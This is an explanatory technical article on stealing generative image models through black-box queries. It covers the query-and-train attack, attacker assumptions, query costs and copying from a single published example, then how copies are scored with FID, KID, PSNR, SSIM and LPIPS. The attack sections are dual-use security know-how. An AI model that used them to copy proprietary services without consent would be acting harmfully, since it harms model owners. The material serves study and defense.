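# Extracting generative image models through black-box queries, and judging the copies

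## What is copied when someone extracts an image generator through queries?

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model using only its answers to queries. Many companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access, so customers can send inputs and receive outputs without getting the model itself. A customer who stores enough of these inputs and outputs can use them to train a second model that may do much the same job. Researchers call the model under attack the victim and the copy the surrogate. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) carried out the first attacks of this kind in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They attacked classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as spam and not spam.

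An attacker who queries an image model gets pictures back. The surrogate reproduces the victim model's behavior. For some victims, this means matching the picture produced for a given input, and for others it means matching only the overall distribution of pictures. The attacker does not get the victim's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the surrogate's weights need not resemble them.

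### Generators that start from noise

The first image models that researchers copied in this way were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN has two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data rather than the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the design in the 2014 paper *Generative Adversarial Nets*, where they compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

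Training alternates between the two networks, and each has its own loss, the number that training pushes down. The discriminator's loss rises when it gives a real photo a low probability of being real, or a generated image a high one. The generator's loss rises when the discriminator scores its images as fake. To lower the generator's loss, the training procedure works backward through the discriminator to find how each generated image would have to change to score higher, then adjusts the generator's weights accordingly. The generator never receives a real photo as input, so all its information about photographs comes through the discriminator.

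In the simplest version of the game, the generator's loss is the discriminator's with the sign flipped. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) explains that this loss goes flat when the discriminator rejects fakes with high confidence, so the generator gets almost no training signal when its images are worst. Practitioners therefore usually have the generator maximize the log probability that the discriminator is mistaken, which keeps the signal strong.

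In theory, if both networks could represent any function, the game would end with the generator's images following the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator could do no better than output one half every time. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this as the ideal equilibrium and adds that the classical convergence conditions fail once both players are neural networks. Real generators fall short of this equilibrium. *Stealing Machine Learning Models* (Hu and Pang, 2021) treats that shortfall as central to extraction, because an outsider sees the generator's images but not the training photos, so a faithful copy reproduces the generator's errors too. Success can therefore mean matching the victim or performing the task itself well, and a copy can do one without the other.

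After training, the owner usually discards the discriminator and uses only the generator. In a noise-to-image GAN, a query to the generator is a latent code, which is a string of random numbers. Some owners let outsiders submit codes, and others only publish a batch of generated images. Hu and Pang treat the two cases alike because their attack uses only the images. No latent code has a correct image, so someone copying a bedroom generator wants to reproduce the full range of bedrooms it can make, in roughly the right proportions.

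### Models that turn one image into another

An image translator turns one picture into another, such as a sketch into a photo, a selfie into an anime portrait, or a small blurry image into a large sharp one. How the owner trains it depends on whether matching pairs of input and output images exist.

When each input comes with the output it should produce, the owner can use paired training. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) introduced Pix2Pix, the standard system for this. Penalizing only the pixel difference between the model's output and the true one gives blurry pictures. When several outputs are plausible, their average has the smallest expected squared error, and an average of sharp images is blurry. Pix2Pix keeps a pixel penalty (the average absolute difference, which blurs somewhat less) and adds a discriminator, which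 easily detects blurry images.

The discriminator in Pix2Pix receives the input together with the output, so it can penalize a realistic picture that belongs to some other input. When Isola and colleagues hid the input from the discriminator and dropped the pixel penalty, the generator produced nearly the same picture every time. They tested the variants by generating street scenes from label maps (images that mark which region is road, car, building and so on) and checking whether an off-the-shelf recognition model could recover the labels. The recognition model labeled 22% of pixels correctly for that generator, 57% when the discriminator received the input, 66% when the pixel penalty was also added back, and 80% on real photos.

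Two other properties of Pix2Pix are useful to someone copying it. First, its output for a given input varies only slightly between runs, even with the randomness Isola and colleagues put into the generator, so an attacker can learn most of what a model like this will do with an input from a single query. Second, it can be trained on little data. Isola and colleagues got decent building facades from 400 training pairs, with under two hours of training on one graphics card.

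For many tasks, no matched pairs of images exist. Monet left no photographs of the scenes he painted, and no horse photo has a corresponding zebra photo. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) instead trains on two unmatched sets of images, such as horses and zebras. Its system, CycleGAN, uses a discriminator to make the translated horses look like the zebra photos. That isn't enough on its own, because the discriminator doesn't check whether each output corresponds to its input. A network could pass by assigning every horse photo an arbitrary zebra photo, and infinitely many such assignments exist.

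CycleGAN's remedy is cycle consistency. It trains a second translator in the opposite direction and penalizes any difference between an original image and the same image after a round trip, such as from horse to zebra and back. Zhu and colleagues compare this to translating a sentence from English into French and back, which should return the original sentence. The full system has two translators and two discriminators, and it applies the penalty in both directions. The penalty rules out many arbitrary assignments, but it doesn't define a correct zebra for each horse, and none exists. Someone who later copies a CycleGAN can therefore judge the copy's output for a particular input only against what the victim returned.

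Super-resolution, the enlargement of a small image with plausible new detail, is a paired task, and the pairs are easy to make. In *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016) shrank 350,000 photos by a factor of four per side, which leaves one pixel in sixteen. The small version was the input and the original photo the target. Many different sharp images shrink to the same small one, so a model that minimizes squared pixel error again averages over the possibilities and produces overly smooth textures. Their system, SRGAN, adds a discriminator and compares features computed by a separate, already trained recognition network instead of comparing pixels. Unlike the horse-and-zebra task, this one has a true answer for each input, so anyone who holds the original photos can check a victim's or surrogate's output against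 them.

### The attack, and what the attacker knows

The attack itself is short. The attacker first chooses a query set, the inputs to send: random latent codes for a noise-to-image GAN, ordinary public photos for an image translator. Next the attacker submits them and stores every answer. Finally the attacker trains a surrogate on the stored material. Against a noise-to-image GAN this means training a new GAN in which the victim's images take the place of real photos. Against a translator it means training on the pairs of input and answer. Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Model Extraction Attacks in GAN-Based Image Translation via Domain Shift Mitigation*, write the goal for translators as

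$$\min_{F_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\; d\big(F_A(x),\, F_V(x)\big)$$

where $F_V$ is the victim, $F_A$ the surrogate, $x$ an image from the attacker's query set and $d$ some measure of distance between two images. The true target image appears nowhere in the formula.

Szyller, Duddu and colleagues (2021), who made the first extraction attack on image translators, point out in *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal* that the attacker's training can be simpler than the owner's. The owner of a style-transfer model often has to train without pairs of original and styled images because none exist. Each query gives the attacker such a pair, so the attacker can collect as many as the query budget allows and use the simpler paired method.

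In a black-box attack, the attacker can use the model but can't look inside it. Szyller and colleagues assume an attacker who knows what the service is for, which is enough to pick a sensible kind of surrogate, but who doesn't know the victim model's exact architecture, weights or training data. They also assume that the attacker has none of the style images, because the owner keeps them secret. That assumption fits a privately commissioned cartoon style better than it fits Monet, one of their test cases, whose paintings are easy to find. Mi and colleagues make much the same assumptions and stress that, as a result, the attacker's public photos will probably differ from the secret training photos, and the victim's outputs may be poor on unfamiliar inputs. Hu and Pang also consider a stronger attacker, who has somehow obtained the victim's discriminator and part of its training data, neither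 of which an ordinary customer has.

The most obvious motive is money. A copy lets its owner stop paying per image, or sell the same service for less, without having gathered the data or hired the engineers. Tramèr and colleagues describe two other motives, for copying classifiers. A copy may leak information about private training data, and someone who wants to evade a spam or malware filter can practice on a copy of it. Hu and Pang show that a copied generator can also help its owner generate a different kind of image. They used 50,000 queries to copy a GAN that its makers had trained on about three million bedroom photos, then continued training the copy on classroom photos. The result imitated classrooms better than a GAN trained on classrooms from scratch.

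The queries don't cost much. Hu and Pang priced 90,000 of them at $133.50, but they used the rate for Google's image-analysis service, which doesn't generate images. Mi and colleagues found that three image-translation services charged between $0.0064 and $0.09 per image. At those rates, 90,000 queries would cost about $580 to $8,100, still probably far less than building the original model.

### Other attacks that sound similar

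NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines model extraction as the use of queries to learn about a model's architecture and parameters. The work on image models mostly aims at something looser. Szyller and colleagues say outright that their attacker isn't after an exact replica, only comparable output. Either way the object is the model, which separates extraction from several attacks that people confuse with it:

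- Data reconstruction recovers training examples, such as an actual photo that the owner trained on.
- Membership inference determines whether one particular image was in the training set.
- Prompt stealing works out the text that someone typed to produce a generated picture.
- Weight theft takes the file of parameters itself, for instance by breaking into a server, and gives the thief the original model.

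### Why methods for copying classifiers don't carry over

Tramèr and colleagues could sometimes recover a classifier exactly, and the reason is easy to see in the simplest case. A logistic regression with two categories multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1. Anyone who sees $p$ can undo the squeezing:

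$$w \cdot x + \beta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The attacker knows both $x$ and $p$, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and constant $\beta$. With $d$ features there are $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ random queries will almost always determine them. Against a handwritten-digit recognition model that the researchers had trained in their own account on Amazon's service, a version of this attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. Returning only labels, without confidences, didn't prevent extraction, but it increased the number of queries needed by up to a hundred times.

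Deeper classifiers don't reduce to a few equations, but their outputs still help an attacker choose the next query. A classifier divides its possible inputs into regions, one for each category, and copying it means finding the borders between those regions. According to Mi and colleagues, a changed label means a query has crossed a border, and a changed confidence means it has moved nearer to one or further away. The attacker can then aim the remaining queries at the places where the border is still uncertain.

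An image translator returns a translated image, which has no equivalent of a classifier's decision border. The image contains far more raw information than a classifier's single label, since a color image of 256 by 256 pixels holds nearly 200,000 numbers. But nobody knows which output images reveal most about the victim, so the attacker has no comparable rule for choosing the next input. Mi and colleagues accept this and work on how the surrogate trains instead of how the queries are chosen.

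Hu and Pang point to a second difference, in how the copy is evaluated. A copied classifier can be tested by running it on labeled examples and counting the errors. A noise-to-image GAN has no labeled examples to run, and its copy may never produce the same picture as the victim, so the comparison has to be between whole collections of images.

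## What counts as a successful copy, and what do the standard scores compute?

Agreement with the victim is how closely a surrogate's pictures match the victim's. Task quality is how closely they match the real target, such as real Monet paintings or the true high-resolution photo. If a super-resolution victim always makes brick walls slightly too red, a surrogate that gets the red right does the task better but agrees less with the victim.

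### Accuracy and fidelity in classifiers

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, organized the study of copied classifiers around this distinction. They call the two goals accuracy and fidelity:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr\big[F_A(x) = y\big], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr\big[F_A(x) = F_V(x)\big]$$

Here $F_A(x)$ is the label the surrogate gives to input $x$, $F_V(x)$ is the victim's label and $y$ is the correct label. If the victim is right on 90% of inputs, a surrogate with perfect fidelity is also right on 90%, because it repeats every error, while a surrogate with perfect accuracy agrees with the victim on only 90%.

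An attacker who wants a free substitute for a paid service needs accuracy, while one who wants to develop attacks on the surrogate and then use them against the victim model needs fidelity, since the attacks transfer only if both models make the same mistakes.

The strictest version of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the two models give the same output on every possible input, including inputs unlike any normal data. Even a functionally equivalent copy wouldn't reveal the victim's exact weights. Jagielski and colleagues point out that in a common type of network, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves every output unchanged, so no set of queries can distinguish the two versions.

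When the victim is a good classifier, a surrogate's accuracy and fidelity are close. Wherever the victim is right, the surrogate is right exactly when it matches the victim, so the two scores can't differ by more than the victim's error rate. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the victim read house numbers with 97.36% accuracy, and a surrogate trained with 4,000 queries reached 97.07% accuracy and 97.61% fidelity. Generative image models have a similar but much looser limit, derived below.

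Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained surrogates of a clothing classifier on the same victim-labeled data, changing only the randomness in training. Agreement was about 93.4% on ordinary test images, but fell to 67.1% on images altered to fool the victim and 60.2% on random pixels. Using the victim's own random seeds raised agreement on ordinary images only to 93.7%. Some disagreement is therefore normal even for an attacker with nearly ideal information, and an agreement score means little unless the tester reports which inputs were used.

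### The same words with opposite meanings

Later work on classifiers, such as *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), kept the terms accuracy and fidelity, but work on image models used them inconsistently. In their January 2021 preprint, *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Hu and Pang call closeness to the victim "accuracy" and closeness to the victim's training data "fidelity". They swapped the two names in the version presented at the ACSAC security conference that December, so their usage then matched that of Jagielski and colleagues. A reader who takes a definition from one version and a number from the other will mistake one measure for the other.

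| Source | Closeness to the victim's outputs | Closeness to the real target |
|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | fidelity | accuracy |
| Hu and Pang, January 2021 preprint | accuracy | fidelity |
| Hu and Pang, December 2021 conference version | fidelity | accuracy |
| Mi and colleagues | fidelity | capability |

Hu and Pang's numbers are also distances in both versions, so a lower "accuracy" is better. The terms "agreement" and "task quality" avoid these problems.

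### Comparing sets and comparing pairs

Two classifier labels either match or don't. Two pictures can differ slightly or a lot, so both goals need a measure of distance between pictures. A set-level score compares two collections of images without matching up individual images. A paired score compares two images of the same scene, or two outputs for the same input. Research on copied image models mostly uses these five:

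| Score | What it compares | Better direction | Value for a perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | two sets | lower | 0 |
| KID | two sets | lower | about 0 |
| PSNR | two images | higher | infinite |
| SSIM | two images | higher | 1 |
| LPIPS | two images | lower | 0 |

The type of victim model limits which scores can be used. Noise-to-image GANs allow only set-level scores, while super-resolution allows paired scores for both goals. In style transfer, such as turning horses into zebras, task quality needs a set-level score because there is no correct zebra picture to compare each output against. A tester could still directly compare the victim's and the surrogate's outputs for the same horse picture.

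The published style-transfer experiments don't report that direct comparison. Mi and colleagues define agreement as the average distance between the two models' outputs for the same input, but for style transfer they measure it with FID and KID. Szyller and colleagues use FID. If a surrogate turned selfies into exactly the same anime portraits as the victim but gave each portrait to the wrong person, its set of outputs would be identical to the victim's, so FID and KID would indicate a perfect match. The scores in these experiments therefore show whether the surrogate makes the same kind of pictures as the victim, but not whether it makes the same picture from a given photo.

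### FID

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, a tester first runs every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognize objects in photos, and stops just before the network chooses a category. At that point the network has reduced the image to 2,048 numbers, called features, which respond to visual content such as shapes and textures. The tester then calculates the mean of each feature over the whole set, and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. For two sets with means $m_1, m_2$ and covariance matrices $C_1, C_2$,

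$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_1 - m_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(C_1 + C_2 - 2\,(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the means. $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the second term is zero when the covariance matrices are equal.

Suppose there is a single feature, normally distributed in both sets, with mean 0 and variance 1 in one set and mean 1 and variance 4 in the other. The means differ by 1, which contributes $1^2 = 1$. The variances contribute $1 + 4 - 2\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 1$, so the FID is 2. In one dimension, the variance term is the squared difference between the standard deviations, here $(2-1)^2$.

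FID treats the features as if they followed a multidimensional normal distribution, which the mean and covariance describe completely. Differences between the sets that don't change the mean or covariance have no effect on the score. Heusel and colleagues made this simplification for practical reasons, then tested the score on celebrity photos. They damaged the photos in steps with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, and black and white specks, and in another test replaced some of the faces with unrelated photos. FID rose with each increase in damage.

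The researchers who introduced FID compared 50,000 generated images with reference statistics from the whole training set in their GAN experiments. Later researchers often had far fewer images, and FID tends to come out too high on small sets. Szyller and colleagues also note that what counts as a high or low FID depends on the kind of images, so there is no general threshold for a good score.

### KID

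*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) introduced the Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, as an alternative that uses the same features but doesn't assume a normal distribution. It starts from a function, called a kernel, that gives a similarity for any two images with feature vectors $x$ and $y$:

$$k(x,y) = \Big(\tfrac{1}{d}\,x^{\top}y + 1\Big)^3$$

where $d$ is the number of features, 2,048. KID adds the average similarity between images within the first set to the average within the second, then subtracts twice the average similarity between images from different sets. If the sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel on average. For two samples of $s$ images each, *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) writes the estimate as

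$$\frac{1}{s(s-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'}k(x_i,x_{i'}) + \frac{1}{s(s-1)}\sum_{j\neq j'}k(y_j,y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{s^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The first two sums leave out each image's similarity to itself, which makes the estimate correct on average even for small samples. The estimate can therefore fall slightly below zero when the sets are very similar. Testers usually repeat the calculation on random subsets and average the results. *Demystifying MMD GANs* used 100 subsets of 1,000 images each.

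The single-feature case shows what the cube does. Multiplying out gives $(xy+1)^3 = 1 + 3xy + 3x^2y^2 + x^3y^3$, and with very many images the KID becomes

$$3\,(\Delta\,\text{mean})^2 + 3\,(\Delta\,\text{mean square})^2 + (\Delta\,\text{mean cube})^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two sets. KID is therefore sensitive to skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution, as well as to its mean and spread. For the two normal distributions above, the means are 0 and 1, the mean squares 1 and 5, and the mean cubes 0 and 13, so the KID is $3 + 48 + 169 = 220$. The FID was 2. The two scores have different scales, and their sizes can't be compared with each other. On real Inception features, KIDs are usually small fractions, and papers often multiply them by 100 or 1,000 before printing them.

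The expansion has no terms above the cube, so two different distributions can still have a KID of zero. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024) makes the same point about a fourth-power kernel, which can't distinguish distributions that differ only in moments above the fourth (the mean fourth power).

### PSNR and SSIM

The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is the simplest of the paired scores. It depends only on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels:

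$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}}{\sqrt{\text{MSE}}}$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image, and the unit is the decibel (dB). The square root of the MSE is easier to interpret because it gives the typical pixel error in brightness steps. If that error is 5, the PSNR is $20\log_{10}(255/5) \approx 34.15$ dB. An error of 10 gives 28.13 dB. Halving the error always adds about 6 dB. Szyller and colleagues give the correct formula but describe the MSE as the difference between pixel values and their mean, which is the variance of a single image.

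PSNR takes no account of how errors are arranged. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, does so by comparing small windows at the same position in both images. For windows $x$ and $y$,

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\;\times\;\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

where $\mu$ is a window's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by numbers near zero. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Software averages the result over all windows.

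In a window with mean brightness 100 and standard deviation 20, adding 10 to every pixel leaves the pattern intact, while adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10 disturbs it. Both changes produce a typical pixel error of 10 and so the same PSNR, 28.13 dB, but SSIM is above 0.99 for the brighter window and about 0.89 for the noisy one. Inverting the pattern, so that light and dark swap around the same mean, makes the covariance negative and can push SSIM close to −1, although most reported values lie between 0 and 1.

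### LPIPS

Both of those scores can rate a blurry picture too highly. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares two images by the features they produce inside a recognition network. Unlike FID, it uses several layers of the network and keeps track of where in the image each feature occurs:

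$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw})\big\rVert_2^2$$

At each layer $l$ and position $(h,w)$, the network produces a list of features for each image. The calculation scales each list to length 1, giving $\hat y$ and $\hat y_0$, and subtracts one from the other. It multiplies each feature's difference by a weight from $w_l$, squares the results and adds them up. It averages these sums over the $H_l \times W_l$ positions in the layer, then adds the averages from all the layers. With all weights equal to 1, each position contributes $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists. This is 0 if the lists point the same way and 1 if they are 60 degrees apart.

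The weights come from human judgments. Zhang and colleagues showed people a small image patch and two altered versions, and asked which was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 of these judgments, plus about 29,000 in a separate test where people judged whether two patches were the same. They measured how often each score agreed with people's choices. Random guessing would get 50%. Plain pixel distance, which ranks images in the same order as PSNR, agreed 63.2% of the time, and SSIM 63.1%. Features from three recognition networks agreed between 67.0% and 68.9% of the time, even before the weights were fitted. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so the best network's features closed about half the gap between pixel distance and a human judge.

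Fitting the weights added 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the outputs of real image-processing systems. LPIPS has versions built on different networks, and values from different versions aren't comparable.

### How far agreement and task quality can separate

Two surrogates trained by Mi and colleagues show the goals coming apart in opposite ways. The figures below are KIDs multiplied by 100.

| Task | Victim to real target | Surrogate to real target | Surrogate to victim |
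|---|---|---|---|
| Horse to zebra | 1.21 | 2.55 | 0.32 |
| Photo to Van Gogh | 2.73 | 2.66 | 1.45 |

The zebra surrogate is very close to its victim but twice as far from real zebra photos as the victim is. The Van Gogh surrogate does the task as well as its victim, since the difference between 2.73 and 2.66 is well within the variation that Mi and colleagues report. But it is much further from its victim than the zebra surrogate is from its own. Although scores from different tasks are only roughly comparable, within each row the surrogate does clearly better on one goal than on the other. FID shows the same pattern for the Van Gogh pair. The victim scores 109.78 against real paintings and the surrogate 110.00, while the distance between the two models is 59.09.

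Two models can be equally far from real paintings but in different directions, just as two towns that are each 10 kilometers from a capital can be next to each other or 20 kilometers apart.

The towns can't be more than 20 kilometers apart, though, because the direct route between two places is never longer than a detour. This rule, the triangle inequality, also applies to the square root of FID. That square root is the Wasserstein-2 distance between two normal distributions, meaning the least root-mean-square distance that points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Moving the surrogate's points to the victim's distribution, and from there to that of the real data, is one way of turning the surrogate's distribution into the real one. The best direct way can't be longer. Writing $A$ for the surrogate's images, $V$ for the victim's and $R$ for the real ones,

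$$\sqrt{\text{FID}(A,R)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{FID}(A,V)} + \sqrt{\text{FID}(V,R)}$$

If the surrogate is close to the victim and the victim is close to real data, the surrogate must be close to real data too.

The square root of FID satisfies the triangle inequality, but FID itself does not. For three normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0, 1 and 2, the FID between neighbors is 1, but between the outer two it is 4, which is more than $1 + 1$. The square roots are 1, 1 and 2, which satisfy the inequality because 2 is no more than $1 + 1$.

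Hu and Pang measured all three distances in their GAN experiments. One victim, trained on celebrity faces, had an FID of 3.40 from the real photos, and a surrogate had an FID of 1.02 from that victim. Under the square-root bound, the surrogate's FID from the real photos can be at most $(\sqrt{1.02}+\sqrt{3.40})^2 \approx 8.1$, and the measured value was 4.93. Adding the two FIDs gives only 4.42, which is below the measured value. The square-root bound holds for all eight victim and surrogate pairs they tested with 50,000 queries, but the simple sum is too low for seven of them.

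The same inequality also limits how much a surrogate can improve on its victim:

$$\sqrt{\text{FID}(A,R)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\text{FID}(V,R)} - \sqrt{\text{FID}(A,V)}$$

Hu and Pang's weaker victim for church photos had an FID of 12.72 from the real photos, and their best surrogate of it had an FID of 2.21 from the victim. From those two numbers alone, the surrogate's FID from the real photos could be anywhere between about 4.3 and 25.5. The measured value was 14.56. Because the range is so wide, agreement with the victim gives a useful guarantee of task quality only when both distances are small.

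Other scores have similar bounds. *Refereeing the Referees* classifies the distance behind KID as a pseudo-metric, meaning that it obeys the triangle inequality but can be zero for two different distributions. The inequality therefore holds for the square root of the true KID, though individual estimates can violate it slightly or be negative. For PSNR, the inequality applies to the root-mean-square pixel error. If a surrogate's image is 34.15 dB from the victim's, and the victim's is 34.15 dB from the true photo, each error is 5 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The surrogate's error against the true photo is then at most 10, so its PSNR is at least 28.13 dB.

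### What the attacker can measure

An attacker can always measure agreement by sending the victim extra inputs, keeping the answers out of training, and comparing them with the surrogate's outputs. When Mi and colleagues copied commercial cartoon filters, they set aside 200 face photos and 150 landscapes for this purpose. They report only agreement for those services because measuring task quality would have required the companies' private cartoon images.

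Szyller and colleagues build this limitation into their definition of the attack. Their attacker has no examples of the secret style, so they use the surrogate's agreement with the victim as a stand-in for task quality. The attacker reasons that if the surrogate's pictures look like the victim's, and the victim has the style, then so does the surrogate. The triangle bound makes this reasoning precise, but the attacker knows only the surrogate's distance from the victim and has to take the victim's distance from the real target on trust.

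The limitation also affects training. A GAN's quality goes up and down during training, so an attacker has to choose which saved version to keep. Hu and Pang point out that a real attacker can't choose the one closest to the victim's training data. They therefore keep the version with the best agreement and report its task quality, even if another version came closer to the real photos.

Szyller and colleagues also assume that someone copying a super-resolution model lacks the true high-resolution photos, which is too strict when the attacker makes the queries by shrinking sharp photos and can use the originals as the correct answers. In other cases, public images can partly substitute for the owner's collection, as published Monet paintings do for a Monet surrogate, though the results will differ somewhat. If a style exists only in a company's private files, an outsider can measure only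 how closely the copy's outputs match the target model's.

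## Why do a model's outputs give its function away?

Engineers often train one model on another model's outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation. A trained model (the teacher) produces outputs for a set of inputs, and a new model (the student) learns to reproduce them. The usual aim is a smaller model that does the same job with less computation. Model extraction is distillation without the owner's consent, with the victim as teacher and the surrogate as student.

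A model's outputs can be better training material than the data it learned from. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, recall that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues found in 2014 that it was easier to train a classifier on another classifier's outputs than on the correct labels. Part of the reason may be that a confidence of 0.7 that an email is spam carries more information than the label "spam". Image models don't return confidences, so they need a different explanation, which depends on the type of model being copied.

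### Samples from a noise-to-image GAN

Training a GAN requires samples of real photos but no description of their distribution. Someone copying the finished generator likewise needs samples from the generator's distribution, and each query returns one.

Estimating the odds of a loaded die from its rolls is a small version of the same problem. After 50,000 rolls, the share of sixes will typically be within 0.2 percentage points of the true probability. But very rare outcomes are easy to miss. If a generator makes one kind of picture once in 100,000 tries, there is a 61% chance that 50,000 outputs will include none of that kind, which is one way a copy can lose rare image types.

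Hu and Pang argue that the surrogate's task is also easier than the victim's, because a generator is a "much simpler deterministic function" than whatever process produces real photos. A surrogate with the victim's architecture could in principle match it perfectly, since the victim's own weights would do so, whereas there may be no weights that reproduce the distribution of real photos. But training won't necessarily find matching weights, and in Hu and Pang's experiments it came close without reaching them.

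An attacker who chooses the latent codes knows which code produced which image, and can train a copy on the pairs. Chang and Lu did this in *TinyGAN* (2020) to compress a model rather than steal one. Their teacher was BigGAN, a large generator that makes an image from a latent code and a category, such as an animal species. They treated BigGAN as a black box, collected 3,000 pairs per category, and trained a student with one-sixteenth as many parameters to produce the same image from the same code. Their main results used 398 animal categories, or about 1.2 million pairs, although 1,000 pairs per category already worked well.

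When Chang and Lu trained the same small network on real photos alone, training often failed, but it never collapsed when they used BigGAN's pairs of codes and images. They attribute the usual difficulty of GAN training to the lack of such pairs, because the generator then has to follow a discriminator that keeps changing, whereas a pair gives it a fixed image to match for each code.

Matching only the pixels of each pair gave blurry images, so Chang and Lu added a discriminator to tell the student's images from BigGAN's, and a penalty on differences between the discriminator's features for the two images. They also used some real photos. The table shows the student's FID against real photos with different parts of the training removed.

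| Training | FID from real photos |
|---|---|
| Everything | 24.2 |
| Without real photos | 28.8 |
| Without the feature penalty | 54.4 |
| Without the discriminator's comparison to BigGAN's images | 60.5 |
| Pixel differences only | 107.9 |

BigGAN scored 19.8. The version without real photos is the closest to what an attacker could do. It scored 28.8, about the same as the 29.0 of an older GAN that learned from real photos and whose generator has about 13 times as many parameters. These scores measure task quality, and the evidence for agreement with BigGAN is weaker, mainly side-by-side pictures and a moderate correlation (0.54) between the categories where the two models do badly. The student also produced blurry or unrealistic patches when it had to learn all 1,000 of BigGAN's categories at once, so a small surrogate may be unable to hold everything in the victim's answers.

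### Matched pairs from an image translator

Training a horse-to-zebra model determines which zebra image it produces for each horse image. An attacker can therefore collect matched pairs by querying the model and use them for the simpler paired training that Szyller and colleagues described.

*GAN Compression* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this helps by training smaller versions of CycleGAN in two ways. One repeated the unpaired training with a smaller network. The other trained on pairs, using the original model's outputs as the correct answers. As the networks shrank, the quality of the unpaired versions fell sharply, while that of the paired versions stayed fairly stable. The paired versions needed up to 14.9 times less computation than the original without losing quality. Li and colleagues explain that a network needs a lot of capacity to discover an ambiguous mapping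 between two sets of images, but much less to learn a mapping that another model has already found.

An outsider might gain less than they did, because their student models started with the original model's discriminator, which a customer never receives. They found that starting from a random discriminator often made training unstable.

The advantage is less clear when the victim's owner had true pairs from the start. Li and colleagues argue that the victim's outputs then add nothing to the true targets, and say that imitating them did not improve a small Pix2Pix model that turned label maps into street scenes. But in one of their own comparisons, on a label-recovery test like the one Isola and colleagues used, imitation raised the small model's score from 32.57 to 35.67, while the victim scored 42.06. An attacker who lacks the true targets has to rely on the victim's outputs anyway.

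### Copying a model from one published example

The strongest evidence that outputs reveal a translator's function comes from attacks that used almost no outputs. Spingarn and Michaeli (2024), in *Imitating the Functionality of Image-to-Image Models Using a Single Example*, copied models without sending a single query. Companies and researchers who keep a model private often publish a picture of what it does, with an input next to its output. Spingarn and Michaeli took one such pair, $x$ and $f(x)$, and trained a surrogate $g_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ to minimize the squared pixel difference:

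$$\min_\theta \lVert f(x) - g_\theta(x)\rVert^2$$

They did this for several models that analyze microscope images of cells and tissue. They didn't know the victims' architectures, so they used a U-Net, a common network for turning one image into another.

| What the victim does | Source of the example | Size in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines cell nuclei | company website | 350 × 700 |
| Detects tumors | company website | 350 × 700 |
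| Finds microglia (immune cells) in brain tissue | figure in a paper | 512 × 512 |
| Converts one tissue stain into another | supplementary files of a paper | 256 × 256 |
| Predicts where collagen fibers are | figure in a paper | 320 × 320 |
| Marks cancerous tissue | figure in a paper | 512 × 512 |

On test images, agreement with the victim was above 31 dB in every case, a typical pixel error of about 7 brightness steps or less out of 255. But the tests were small. When Spingarn and Michaeli couldn't find a second pair from the same model, they cut the only one in half, trained on one half and tested on the other. Both halves show the same tissue under the same conditions, so this is easier than testing on a new image.

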